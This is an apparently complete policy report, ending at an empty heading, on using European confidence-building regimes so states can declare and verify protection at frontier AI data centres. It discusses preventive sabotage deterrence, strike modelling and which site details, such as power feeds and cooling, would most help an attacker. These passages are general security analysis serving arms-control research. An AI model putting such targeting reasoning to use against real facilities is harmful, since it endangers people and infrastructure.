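# Using the Vienna Document, Open Skies and CFE Tools to Declare Protection at AI Sites

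## Why protection at AI data centres worries rivals, and the three European regimes

In the early 1990s the states of Europe and North America agreed on tools for showing one another what armed forces they had and what those forces were doing. They exchanged data every year, announced large exercises in advance, let foreign aircraft fly over with cameras, and opened their bases to inspectors. Most of these tools are in three agreements, whose drafters had tanks, guns and aircraft in mind: the Vienna Document, the Treaty on Open Skies, and the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE Treaty).

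The data centres behind the most capable AI models now raise similar suspicion. Their owners have good reason to protect them, but a rival state that sees sealed networks, buried halls or air defence cannot easily tell ordinary security from preparation for a breakout, meaning a bid for a decisive AI lead that rivals could no longer stop. Could the European tools let a state declare its protection and let a rival confirm the declaration? Researchers have proposed applying the Vienna Document to military AI, and others have worked on verifying agreements about AI, but nobody appears to have published a scheme for declaring the protection of a site.

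### AI sites and their protection

An AI site is a data centre that trains or runs the most capable AI models, together with its power supply and grounds. It differs from an ordinary data centre in scale. According to Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare*, training can use clusters of more than 100,000 GPUs (specialised chips that do the arithmetic), and a single training run may soon need up to a gigawatt of power, enough for a city.

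Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) lists the targets inside a data centre: the chips, proprietary software, training data and model weights. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has, for most purposes, copied the model. Cooling systems, electrical transformers and generators matter just as much to an attacker, because losing them can take a large cluster offline even if every chip is intact. Brookings also notes that data centres are costly to conceal. A rival will therefore often know where an AI site is but have much less idea what its owner intends to do with it.

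A protective measure is anything that makes an AI site harder to steal from, sabotage or destroy. It helps to sort these measures by threat, because Brookings treats theft, sabotage and physical attack as separate risks, and a rival will interpret the measures against each one differently.

Measures against theft keep weights, software and chips from leaving the site. They include encryption, staff vetting, locked halls and isolating the training network from the internet. Some chips need more guarding than others. Brookings points out that Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips are fairly easy to smuggle, while the much larger Cerebras WSE-3 is far harder to steal.

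A saboteur may steal nothing and instead corrupt the training data, hide a flaw in a delivered component or tamper with the cooling controls, and the owner might blame the resulting failures on bad luck. Measures against sabotage therefore include checks on suppliers, monitoring for unexplained faults in a training run, separate control networks for power and cooling, and backup copies at another location. Guards, fences and vetting protect against both thieves and saboteurs.

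Brookings lists reinforced construction, underground facilities, anti-drone jamming and air defence as protections against military strike. All are expensive, and Brookings doubts that they would reliably stop a sustained swarm of cheap drones or an attack on the surrounding power infrastructure. Few commercial operators have them. Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026) describes today's data centres as protected against intruders but not against drones and missiles. These measures are also the easiest for a rival to see from above. Encrypting model weights changes nothing that a satellite could photograph, but analysts abroad will ask why an air-defence battery has appeared beside the same building.

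### The argument for preventive sabotage

The best-known reason for alarm about such a site comes from AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. In 2025 they described a form of deterrence they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang start from superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that built it alone might dominate all the others, so its rivals would turn to preventive sabotage, attacking its AI project by cyber or physical means before it succeeded. These attacks could range from quietly degrading a training run to bombing the data centre. Since every major power could do this to every other, none could expect an aggressive bid for dominance to succeed, and each would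 have a reason not to try. The three authors argue that the AI powers are already in this position, because sabotaging an AI project is relatively easy.

Protection affects that last premise. If sabotage deters a breakout because it is easy, then making sabotage harder weakens the deterrent, whatever the owner's motive. An owner who buries data halls for fear of drones also leaves a rival less sure that it could still intervene later.

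A small calculation shows how this can push a rival towards early action. It is an illustration with invented numbers and comes from no published source. Let p be the probability, in the rival's eyes, that the project is a breakout. Sabotage today would succeed with probability s, and after the owner finishes hardening the site with a lower probability s′. A breakout would cost the rival L. Sabotage costs C in retaliation and diplomatic damage, whether or not the suspicion was right. By acting now the rival gains psL − C on average. By waiting until it knows the truth, and then attacking only a real breakout, it gains p(s′L − C). Acting now is the better choice when

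pL(s − s′) > (1 − p)C

The left side is the expected loss from letting the hardening go ahead, and the right side is the expected loss from attacking an innocent project. Take L = 100, C = 10 and s = 0.8. If the new protection lowers the chance of successful sabotage only to s′ = 0.7, early sabotage is the rival's better option once it is more than 50% sure of a breakout. If s′ is 0.3, the threshold drops to about 17%. The hardening may also raise p if the rival takes it as a sign of intent. A declaration that the rival could check might help by lowering p, or by showing that the new measures stop thieves and leave s′ close to s.

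There are serious reasons to doubt the argument, one of which concerns L. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a Center for a New American Security (CNAS) study of American and Chinese competition over artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI at human level across a wide variety of tasks), argues that building AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance. The state that had it would still need to turn it into wealth and power at an acceptable cost, and might sometimes fail. This makes the prize smaller, and so makes sabotage less attractive.

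However, CNAS also allows that AGI's emergence might be neither discrete nor observable. The calculation assumed that a rival that waits will eventually learn the truth. A rival that expects no clear signal has less to gain from waiting and will rely more on what it can see, including the concrete at a data centre.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026) take nearly the opposite view of protection in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, written for RAND, an American research organisation. They propose to deter AI-fuelled conflict by making the whole AI ecosystem more resilient, an approach inspired by developments that steadied the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

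Nuclear history offers support both for the view that protection is stabilising and for the view that it is threatening. Hardened silos and missile submarines eased tensions because neither side could hope to disarm the other with a first strike. Missile shields were seen as destabilising, since a state safe behind one might feel free to strike, and the United States and the Soviet Union restricted them in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Whether a hardened AI site is more like a silo or a shield depends on what it protects. It is like a silo if it protects an economy's ability to keep working after an attack, and like a shield if it protects a project that the rival regards as the threat itself. The same building could well protect both.

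The two positions are easier to reconcile than they look. In the calculation, a rival has no reason to attempt sabotage that would fail anyway. With s at 0.05, it would lose more by attacking than it could gain, however certain it is. A large drop from s to s′ creates the pressure to act early, so the danger is greatest when a state has visibly begun to harden its sites but has not finished.

### Attacks and plans in 2026

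States now have wartime evidence that data centres are targets. On 1 March 2026, in the war that followed an American and Israeli assault on Iran, Iranian drones damaged three facilities of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division. Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026) reports the company's account that drones hit two facilities in the United Arab Emirates directly and that one landing nearby damaged a third in Bahrain. Brookings lists structural damage, interrupted power and additional water damage from the fire-suppression systems.

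The disruption spread well beyond the buildings. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that two of the three availability zones in Amazon's Emirati region went offline. Cloud companies keep such zones apart so that a failure in one leaves the others running. The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services* counts roughly 60 affected services, and Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, mentions banking and payments among those disrupted. According to the Uptime Institute, a data-centre standards body that Tom's Hardware cites, this was the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider.

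The strikes need careful handling as evidence for the sabotage argument, because they hit cloud facilities and no account suggests that Iran was trying to stop an AI breakout. Iranian state media said that the Revolutionary Guard chose the Bahrain facility because it supported American military and intelligence operations. *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), calls the damage moderate and the disruption extensive. Moderate damage might only delay an AI project that kept copies of its weights elsewhere. But Brookings stresses that a frontier site concentrates a lot of value in one place, and that a training cluster could be slow and expensive to rebuild.

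The strikes do show that measures against military attack have an ordinary explanation. An operator in the Gulf could now ask for air defence without having a secret plan for dominance. CSIS also records a strike on 11 March on a data centre in Tehran linked to Bank Sepah, which held salary data for the Revolutionary Guard, so both sides of the war lost facilities. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the Guard threatened to hit an AI site, the Stargate data centre in the Emirates, if American forces bombed Iran's electricity grid.

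The danger between the United States and China is still hypothetical. *Superpowers and AGI*, which CNAS published on 27 August 2026, assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists and works through the choices that would follow. It doesn't forecast whether or when AGI will arrive. It recommends that American policymakers run an exercise to explore the circumstances in which Washington might intervene against a Chinese AGI project and the means it might use. It also recommends that they prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first, and that there be diplomatic channels with China on AI.

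The advice on stealing affects how a rival sees protection. Good locks and encryption do nothing against a bomb, but a state that is counting on copying the leader's model to catch up still has reason to resent them.

Press coverage made the study sound more warlike than its recommendations. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes its author, Jacob Stokes, on sabotage through physical infiltration or cyberattack. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes a passage that ranks missiles and bombs as the last and most dangerous option. Both outlets said Stokes treats AGI as inevitable, which the study's text contradicts. The study is an exercise about intervention, which is different from a proposal to bomb anything.

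The distinction mattered little in Beijing. *Military strikes on China's data centers*, an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, likened talk of armed force against civilian infrastructure to terrorism and warned of what follows once any country's supercomputers or power grids can be treated as a strategic threat. A Chinese official who read it would have good reason to ask for better protection at China's own AI sites. An American analyst might then see the new construction on a satellite image and wonder what it was for.

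When one state's efforts to feel safer make another feel less safe, political scientists call it the security dilemma, a term John Herz coined in 1950. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attack has the advantage over defence and a defensive posture looks the same as an offensive one. AI sites may meet both conditions. Europe in the 1980s came close to meeting them, with two alliances facing each other across Germany, each afraid that the other's next large exercise might turn into an invasion.

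### The three European regimes

A confidence- and security-building measure, or CSBM, is an agreed step that makes military activity more open and predictable without limiting forces. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 contained a modest early version, under which states gave notice of large manoeuvres. The Stockholm Document of 1986 went much further, with the Soviet Union accepting on-site inspection of military activities on its soil.

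The Vienna Document built on the Stockholm Document. The members of the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe, now the OSCE, adopted it in November 1990 and revised it in 1992, 1994, 1999 and 2011. The OSCE has 57 participating states, including the United States, Canada, Russia and the countries of Central Asia. The document is politically binding but is not a treaty, so it needed no parliamentary ratification, and a state that ignores it does not break international law. States share information each year about their land forces and the air forces connected with them, give advance notice of larger activities, and accept visits and inspections to check both. These measures were meant to make it harder to prepare a surprise attack under cover of routine activity. They apply in Europe as far as the Urals and in Central Asia, so they cover American troops in Germany but not American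 bases in Texas.

The Treaty on Open Skies originated in President Eisenhower's 1955 proposal that the United States and the Soviet Union open their territory to each other's reconnaissance aircraft, which Moscow dismissed as licensed spying. President George H. W. Bush revived the idea in 1989 for the members of both alliances, who signed the treaty in Helsinki in March 1992. The treaty is legally binding, but it did not enter into force until January 2002. At its height it had 34 parties. Each party may fly unarmed aircraft with agreed sensors over the whole territory of another, including North America and Siberia, and every other party can obtain the pictures. This let the many members without reconnaissance satellites look for themselves instead of relying on what Washington or Moscow chose to share.

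Unlike the other two regimes, the CFE Treaty cut forces. The 22 states of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed it in Paris in November 1990, the same week the Vienna Document was adopted. It entered into force in 1992 and had 30 parties after the Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia broke up. It too is legally binding, and it covers the area from the Atlantic to the Urals. Each group of states could keep at most 20,000 battle tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters. The treaty aimed to remove the means for surprise attack and large-scale offensive action. By the end of 1995, the parties had destroyed or converted more than 50,000 pieces of equipment.

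The agreements were designed so that information from one could be checked against the others. If a state massed tanks near a border, its CFE data would show how many tanks each unit held and where the unit was normally stationed. If the state called the movement an exercise and the exercise was large enough, the Vienna Document required it to give notice beforehand. An Open Skies flight might photograph tanks at a place that appeared in neither declaration. To hide the build-up, the state would have had to keep its declarations consistent with one another and with the photographs. Russia has since left both the CFE and Open Skies treaties, and the United States has left Open Skies.

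The CFE Treaty also used data exchanges and inspections, but an arms limit differs from a CSBM in what inspectors compare. CFE inspectors counted tanks, and the total mattered because the treaty capped it. Inspectors under the Vienna Document check whether a unit or an exercise matches the state's declaration, so a large number is no violation if the state declared it. The distinction is slightly blurred in practice, because the Vienna Document also restricts how often a state may hold its largest exercises.

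An arms limit on protection at AI sites would require rivals to agree on how much protection is too much, and would leave every site below that level open to thieves and drones. Few governments would sign one after March 2026. A CSBM would let a state bury its data halls and surround them with air defences, as long as it told its rivals and let them check. However, the information it shared could also help an attacker.

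## What a declaration must prove and what it gives away

A state that declares the protection at an AI site wants its rival to worry less, without helping the rival attack. Each of the European tools therefore has to pass two tests. The declaration must be harder to make and confirm for a state planning a breakout than for a state guarding against theft, and it must not show the rival how to attack the site. These tests conflict, since a full set of engineering drawings might prove a lot but would help a saboteur, while a photograph of the front gate would give nothing away but also prove nothing.

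### Telling the two kinds of builder apart

Bayes' rule tells us how far a piece of evidence should change a belief. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 30% chance that a heavily protected site belongs to a breakout project. It then carries out a check that 90% of defensive builders would pass and only 30% of breakout builders would. (These numbers are invented, like those in the earlier calculation.) Out of 100 such sites, 70 are defensive and 63 of them pass, while 30 are breakout sites and 9 of them pass. The rival's new estimate, after a pass, is

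0.3 × 0.3 / (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.09 / 0.72 = 12.5%

Now suppose that breakout builders learn what the inspectors look for, and 85% of them pass. The estimate after a pass is then 0.255 / 0.885, or about 29%, so the rival has learned almost nothing from the inspection.

The difference between the good check and the bad one could decide whether the rival attacks. In the earlier calculation, heavy hardening made early sabotage worthwhile for a rival more than about 17% sure of a breakout. The good check brings a rival that starts at 30% below that threshold, but the bad one leaves it at 30%.

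If a site fails the good check, the estimated chance that it is a breakout site jumps to 75%, because of the 100 sites, 21 breakout sites and 7 defensive ones fail. An honest state that fails, perhaps because a nervous site manager kept a door locked, is worse off than if it had never offered the check.

Most protective measures are poor evidence of peaceful intent, because a builder planning a breakout wants them too. A useful check has to involve something that such a builder would hate to give up. In an example constructed for this report, an owner buries the computers that run hospitals and banks, leaves the training cluster above ground, and lets a rival confirm which is which. A state planning a breakout would most want the training cluster to survive.

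Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, study a harder version of this problem: how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Political scientists often look to costly signals, actions that a state with bad intentions would be unwilling to copy. Patell and Guest doubt that signals that only convey information would work here. If AI could bring overwhelming power, an aggressive state would accept almost any sacrifice to look peaceful while it waited. This is how the pass rate in the example above rises from 30% to 85%.

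They add two difficulties. The first, which they call the power shift problem, is that a state's behavior today may be a poor guide to how it would behave once AI had made it far stronger. The second, which they call the type shift problem, is that a state's intentions may change, because new leaders take over or because the old ones find dominance within reach. A declaration about a site avoids part of the first difficulty, since inspectors check what has been built, not what a government promises to do with its future power. It does not address the second. A government elected next year could start a breakout in the same halls, so any reassurance is short-lived.

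Patell and Guest are more hopeful about the realistic case, in which adversaries are unsure whether AI can bring such power at all, whether the United States is close to it, and whether it would abuse it. Such an adversary needs only enough reassurance to keep its suspicion below the level at which it would attack. Lowering a rival's suspicion from 30% to 12.5% may therefore be enough, even though it doesn't prove innocence.

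### Why arms control is rare

Arms races are expensive, so rivals ought to prefer an agreement that saves money and leaves the balance of power unchanged, yet such agreements are rare. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this is because inspectors who see enough to catch cheating may also see enough to help their own side win a war. The paper finds the usual explanation, that each side expects the other to cheat in secret, incomplete because a state can prove it is complying by letting in enough inspectors.

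In the model, state A monitors state B, which may arm. In each round, A either takes a costly step against B, such as an attack or an arms build-up, or offers B a share of what they are disputing. B chooses whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to invest in arms. The investment costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, A still detects the attempt with probability τ, which is higher when B is open.

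An agreement has to make cheating unattractive to B. Let S be the value that the two states save by avoiding arms and conflict, G the advantage to B of having the new arms over being caught and punished, and δ the weight both give to the next round. B will comply if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right side is the expected gain from cheating. The left side is the reward that B would lose, multiplied by the chance that A finds out, either through monitoring or because the new weapons appear. Coe and Vaynman call the smallest τ that satisfies this condition the transparency requirement. With invented values of δ = 0.9, λ = 0.2, k = 0.1 and S = 2, A must be able to detect a failed attempt about 31% of the time if G is 5, and 43% if G is 6. A must monitor more closely as the prize grows, and a breakout would be a very large prize.

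B also needs to be safe from A. Let W(τ) be what A could get from conflict after monitoring B at level τ, and R what B could get by shutting the inspectors out and arming openly. If each round is worth 1, the whole future is worth 1/(1 − δ), and the agreement can hold only if

1 + δW(τ) + R ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

The 1 on the left is the current round, which the two states have already divided. If they would together get more from breaking the agreement than there is to share, no offer can keep both in it. W(τ) rises as inspectors learn more about B's weaknesses, so the condition fails above some level of monitoring. This ceiling is the security requirement. When A's own intelligence is too weak to police an agreement, the two states reach one only if the minimum monitoring A needs does not exceed that ceiling.

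If monitoring exposed nothing useful for war, W would stay flat and an agreement would always be possible, however large the prize. So even an AI breakout that promised decisive power would not rule out an agreement by itself. Coe and Vaynman show in the article's online appendix that the main results hold when both states can arm.

Coe and Vaynman do not apply their model to AI sites. It covers agreements that limit arms, whereas a declaration of protection limits nothing. The model carries over if "arming" means secretly using a declared site for a breakout, and if the rival rewards honesty by refraining from sabotage. It also assumes that both governments want a deal if the terms are right. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that adversaries must be open to an agreement in principle before the technical problem of sharing information safely matters.

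Between the world wars, the naval powers could monitor compliance with the Washington and London treaties without each other's cooperation, through spies and newspapers, because battleships took years to build in open dockyards. A would find it harder to do without B's cooperation, because AI work is harder to follow from outside. According to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, the United States and China are both prone to fail when observing each other's frontier AI development.

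A state may obstruct inspections for reasons other than hiding weapons, as Iraq did before 2003. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. To confirm this, inspectors needed to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the Special Security Office, which had hidden the programmes and also guarded his life. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq obstructed the visits that endangered him, and senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman argue that this trade-off between proving compliance and protecting Hussein contributed to the war.

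The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which eliminated a class of American and Soviet missiles, is a more encouraging case. American negotiators first asked for inspections anywhere and at any time, then concluded that they couldn't accept such visits to their own factories. They settled for less access and a sensor at a missile plant. The sensor could show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

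Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be milder where the inspected building holds few other secrets, and where a trusted third party inspects it and passes on only the verdict. A commercial data centre in a country with a free press has an advantage here over a training cluster on a military base. A trusted third party is harder to find, since each government would worry that the other had planted spies in it.

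### How recognisable and how entangled AI sites are

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, ask why states manage to control some technologies and not others, when almost all have both civilian and military uses. They look at two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, judging by the technology's physical features, how states develop and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it. Integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors must look more closely when the two uses are hard to distinguish, and what they see is more likely to expose something else if the technology is highly integrated.

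Vaynman and Volpe assessed 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves on the two properties, and divided some into periods to reflect changes in the technology.

| Military and civilian uses | Integration | Main obstacle to agreement | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Low | Little from the technology itself | Long-range missiles since the 1970s |
| Hard to tell apart | Low | Detecting violations | Production of nuclear fuel |
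| Easy to tell apart | High | Exposing other secrets | Warships, combat aircraft, armoured vehicles |
| Hard to tell apart | High | Both | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites since the 1970s |

They call the last row a dead zone. The only agreement they found there was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has major verification problems. They expect AI to fall there too, because its military purpose could be hidden in code and so many other systems will depend on it.

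An AI site, however, is a building full of chips, and buildings are easier to observe than code. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) places large computing clusters between missile silos, which are big and stay put, and biotechnology, where the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a weapon. A cluster is a visible industrial installation, but it may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programmes, and an operator can switch between these uses without altering the building. On Vaynman and Volpe's scales, an AI site is easy to identify, but its purpose is very hard to determine, and it is highly integrated.

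The best argument for declaring the protection at an AI site is that visitors can recognise it while learning little that is sensitive. An air-defence battery is plainly military, and a visitor can tell a fence from a blast wall without seeing a line of code. Locks, guards and network isolation are so common that revealing their existence gives away little, although revealing how they work might give away a lot. The weakness is that a visitor can recognise a measure without knowing the motive for it.

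The history of rockets offers some encouragement. In 1964, an American proposal to freeze missile numbers failed partly because Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch facilities, and Moscow refused the inspections needed to tell them apart. By the early 1970s, the missiles were in hardened silos, while the space rockets still flew from well-known launch centres. This difference was visible from orbit, and Washington stopped asking for inspections. Hardening won't identify the dangerous AI sites in the same way while ordinary operators also have good reason to protect theirs against drones, but owners could deliberately create a visible difference, for example by keeping protected public services in a separate building from the training cluster.

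For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest managing behaviour instead of limiting capabilities. A CSBM for AI sites would tend to do the same. Vaynman and Volpe admit that, under this approach, states can respond to bad behaviour only after the damage is done, and a successful breakout might leave them no chance to respond.

### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Coe and Vaynman credit satellites with making some Cold War agreements possible without inspectors. Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, argues that with AI, stronger monitoring can also leave less room for agreement.

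His example is an imagined agreement under which the United States and China declare every training run above a certain size. A monitor might check this by collecting records of chip use, but the same records could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, how reliable its chips are and how fast the state could mobilise its computing power in a crisis. A rival can also store the records and extract more from them later with better tools. The inspected state therefore assumes the worst and offers less data. This leaves the other side less certain that the agreement is working, and opponents at home use the uncertainty to demand more access. That demand makes the inspected state more afraid of spying, so it offers even less.

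Daley takes the domestic part of this from the 1963 test-ban talks, in which Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, not figures from seismologists. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, which were the ones that needed on-site inspection.

In Coe and Vaynman's terms, better analysis helps by raising the chance of detecting a violation from a given amount of access, but it also raises W, which hurts. Daley shows how the second effect could outweigh the first, but has no measurements to show that it usually does. For site protection, the danger comes mostly from combining information. A rival learns little from a site's guard numbers and backup power alone, but if it adds satellite images and job advertisements, it might work out when a major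 training run will begin. Critics of Open Skies raised a similar worry when they complained that its flights mapped civil infrastructure.

Daley's remedy is filterability. Monitoring should separate the finding on compliance from all other information, and the inspected state should be able to verify what the monitors collected, kept and disclosed. He wants the parties to test how much information leaks when a monitor repeats its questions or combines the answers with other data. He also wants jointly trusted experts to test claims of possible cheating, so that opponents cannot treat every imaginable trick as a fatal flaw. The sensor at the missile plant was filterable in this sense. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, which defends deterrence by preventive sabotage, suggests a modern version in which AI systems might inspect a rival's code and output only "compliant" or "not compliant".

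A site declaration could borrow the idea. In a scheme invented here for illustration, an inspector might report only whether the buried hall connects to the training network. But even a yes-or-no answer leaks information when inspectors ask every year, because if it changes from no to yes, the rival knows roughly when the owner moved its most valuable computers underground. Daley concedes that some leakage is unavoidable and that no procedure can stop intelligence agencies from drawing conclusions from other sources. Researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but whether filtering would withstand a determined state's efforts to defeat it is, in his word, conjecture.

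### How much a disclosed detail helps an attacker

A declaration of AI sites in a standard format would look a lot like the target lists that Cold War planners kept of airfields, missile silos and the facilities that served them. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) considers it plausible that states will target data centres that train and serve military AI, and warns of cyber and supply-chain attacks as well as bombing. Rivals probably know most of the addresses already, so the risk depends on how much the declaration's other details would tell them.

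A 2026 quantitative model of strikes on computing sites partly answers this question. It starts from the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI and projects how much the United States and China will have. China's share of the world total starts at about 14% and falls to 9% by the date of the strike. The model also estimates how much more each chip can do as software improves. It then removes some of the computing power and calculates how much later each country reaches the same level of AI.

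Destroying between 50% and 90% of a country's existing AI computing power in one attack causes little delay, because new chips arrive so quickly. Attacking the few factories that make advanced chips causes a peak delay nearly ten times as long, but mostly if it happens early, before anyone has firm evidence of what the AI can do. Even in the harshest scenario, which destroys 90% of existing capacity and then 90% of whatever the country adds each month, no strike in the last year before superintelligence delays it by more than three years. Striking computing sites and chip factories in a peer state means hitting several dozen targets, and the victim can recover much of the lost time by giving its surviving chips to its leading laboratory.

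Suppose a declaration revealed enough about every site to raise an attacker's chance of destroying each one from 60% to 90%. If the sites are of similar size, the attacker can expect to destroy 90% of the computing power instead of 60%. In the model, a single attack achieves little at either level of destruction, so the details would be worth less to the attacker than their sensitivity suggests.

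This conclusion depends on assumptions that may not hold. In the model, the victim keeps building at full speed, but investors and insurers might well refuse to support that. The model also leaves out cyberattacks and insider sabotage, where a single disclosed weakness could be enough. It counts each site as one target, although destroying a site might require hits on several data halls or grid connections. If 40 sites each needed four hits, the attacker would have to plan 160 hits. Site plans showing that each site depended on a single substation would cut that to 40. If the attacker also hits chip factories, destroying more computing power at the start matters more, because the victim can't replace it quickly.

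A rival may also want only a few years' delay, if it expects to catch up or negotiate in that time. The most damaging details to disclose are therefore those that would help it keep a site out of action, such as where the power comes in, which transformers have no spare, and how long the cooling system would take to replace. A rival doesn't need any of these details to judge whether a site's protection is meant to stop thieves or bombers.

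## Yearly data exchange: declaring sites and their protection

The Vienna Document and the CFE Treaty both rely on a yearly declaration, which gives a rival something definite to check. The Vienna Document is the better model for AI sites because it lets a state own as much as it likes, provided the state reports what it owns.

### What states declare under the Vienna Document

By 15 December each year, every participating state sends all the others a description of its land and air forces, valid from 1 January. OSCE's *Vienna Document 1999 of the Negotiations on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1999) sets out the contents, and the 2011 revision kept most of them. The state first lays out its chain of command, naming each formation and unit down to the brigade or regiment, which typically has a few thousand soldiers.

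For every land formation and combat unit, the state then gives the headquarters location, the authorised peacetime strength and whether the unit is active. It also gives the numbers, by type, of tanks, helicopters, armoured vehicles, vehicle-mounted anti-tank missile launchers, armoured bridge-layers and artillery of at least 100 mm calibre. An invented entry might read "7th Mechanised Brigade, under the 2nd Division, active, 3,200 personnel, 58 tanks of one named type, 24 howitzers of another." Air forces report down to the wing or air regiment, giving the air base and the numbers of combat aircraft and helicopters. According to *Vienna Document 2011*, an OSCE article about the revision, states also agreed on a standard accuracy for the coordinates of their formations.

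The format has a line for "look-alikes", vehicles that resemble armoured personnel carriers or infantry fighting vehicles but do a different job. Declaring them helps stop an inspector, or an analyst with a photograph, from counting them as the vehicles they resemble.

States also report the major weapons they plan to deploy in the coming year, and how far these will add to or replace existing ones. They must give the purpose, dates and place of any temporary increase that adds more than 1,000 troops to an active combat unit for more than 21 days.

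Each year, a state must accept one evaluation visit for every 60 units it reports, or part of 60, up to a maximum of 15 visits. A state with 150 units must therefore accept three. The same rule would produce almost no visits to AI sites, since a country with 40 sites would have to accept only one a year. Requiring one visit for every five sites would raise that to eight, but each extra site a state declared would then be much more likely to add a visit, which would give the state a reason to leave sites out of its declaration.

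The present exchange covers armed forces, so it would leave out a commercial AI data centre. It would also leave out the site's most conspicuous protection, surface-to-air missiles, because they aren't on the list of weapons.

The document's second chapter, on defence planning, covers what states intend to do. Within three months of approving its military budget, a state sends the others a written statement of its defence policy, doctrine and plans for its forces, including major military construction programmes that are under way or about to start. The state also reports its past spending and any estimates it has for the next five years, with a figure for research and development. The others have two months to ask questions, which the state must make every effort to answer fully and promptly. It must also report whether it carried out the plans it announced earlier. This last duty would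 be useful at AI sites, because a government that announced one buried hall in 2027 and had built four by 2029 would be expected to explain the difference.

### What inspectors do with a declaration

The CFE exchange follows the same calendar but focuses on the equipment that the treaty limits and links it to declared places. If a unit's holdings in any limited category change by 10% or more, the state must report the new figure within five days. The declared unit at its site is an object of verification, which inspectors have a right to visit. Many brigades appear in both exchanges, so the two sets of figures should agree. *Recent Developments in the Field of Arms Control* (von Arx, 2012) describes the European agreements as complementary and mutually reinforcing, and this overlap is one example.

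Suppose inspectors visit the invented brigade above and count 75 tanks. Since the state declared 58, it has to explain the other 17. Without a declaration, the inspectors could conclude little from the count, because nobody knows how many tanks a peaceful brigade ought to have.

There is no agreed standard for how much concrete an innocent data centre needs, so inspectors would argue about whether a site had too much. They could settle much more easily whether the owner had described the concrete truthfully. A false description would be strong evidence of bad intentions, although an accurate one wouldn't rule them out. These checks depend on up-to-date declarations, and Russia no longer supplies its data.

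### Miotto's proposal for military AI

In *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Nicolò Miotto of the OSCE's Conflict Prevention Centre works out how states could use the document for AI. He says only one rather general study had examined this question before. He discusses AI that improves equipment the Vienna Document already covers, such as tanks and combat aircraft, and leaves out warships and nuclear command systems. Because he writes about weapons rather than data centres, any application to AI sites extends his argument.

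Miotto would begin with the chapters on defence planning, risk reduction and contacts. States would add to their defence-planning statements what they spend on military AI, what research they are doing on it, which weapons use it and how their doctrine has changed. Senior officers would discuss this information at the seminars on military doctrine that the OSCE already holds. If an AI-guided drone strayed across a border, the state that owned it could explain the accident through existing points of contact. States would also demonstrate new AI-equipped weapons to one another. An army could show an armoured vehicle finding its own route but keep the software and training data to itself.

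He prefers these chapters because states are more likely to accept them than the ones that send foreign observers to military activities. Research on similar measures for cyber forces supports his view. It suggests that even unfriendly states may exchange cyber doctrines and describe how they organise their cyber forces, while only like-minded states are open to outsiders watching their cyber exercises. OSCE states adopted 16 voluntary cyber measures between 2013 and 2016.

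Miotto excludes software inspection partly because it would expose the flaws in a state's weapons to its adversaries. It is also very uncertain whether anyone can test military AI well enough to confirm that it behaves as designed, so inspectors with full access might still learn little. Miotto thinks states can do without software inspection. He argues that when a drone with AI navigation appears at a border, the neighbours may care more about why it is there than about how well it navigates.

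This reasoning suits fences, blast walls and air defence, which inspectors can examine without accessing any software. It is less convincing for the site as a whole, because a training cluster looks the same whatever it trains, while a neighbour can interpret what a drone patrolling a border is doing. Miotto avoids this difficulty by considering only AI built for specific tasks and treating AGI as strictly hypothetical.

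The measures that states would accept most readily are also easy to fake. A ministry planning a breakout could write a doctrine as reassuring as any other, so a defence-planning statement is most useful when it mentions something a rival can check later, such as construction.

Because of the war in Ukraine, Miotto does not expect states to amend the Vienna Document soon. He therefore recommends voluntary measures and suggests that states outside the OSCE create their own versions.

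### A declaration for one imaginary site

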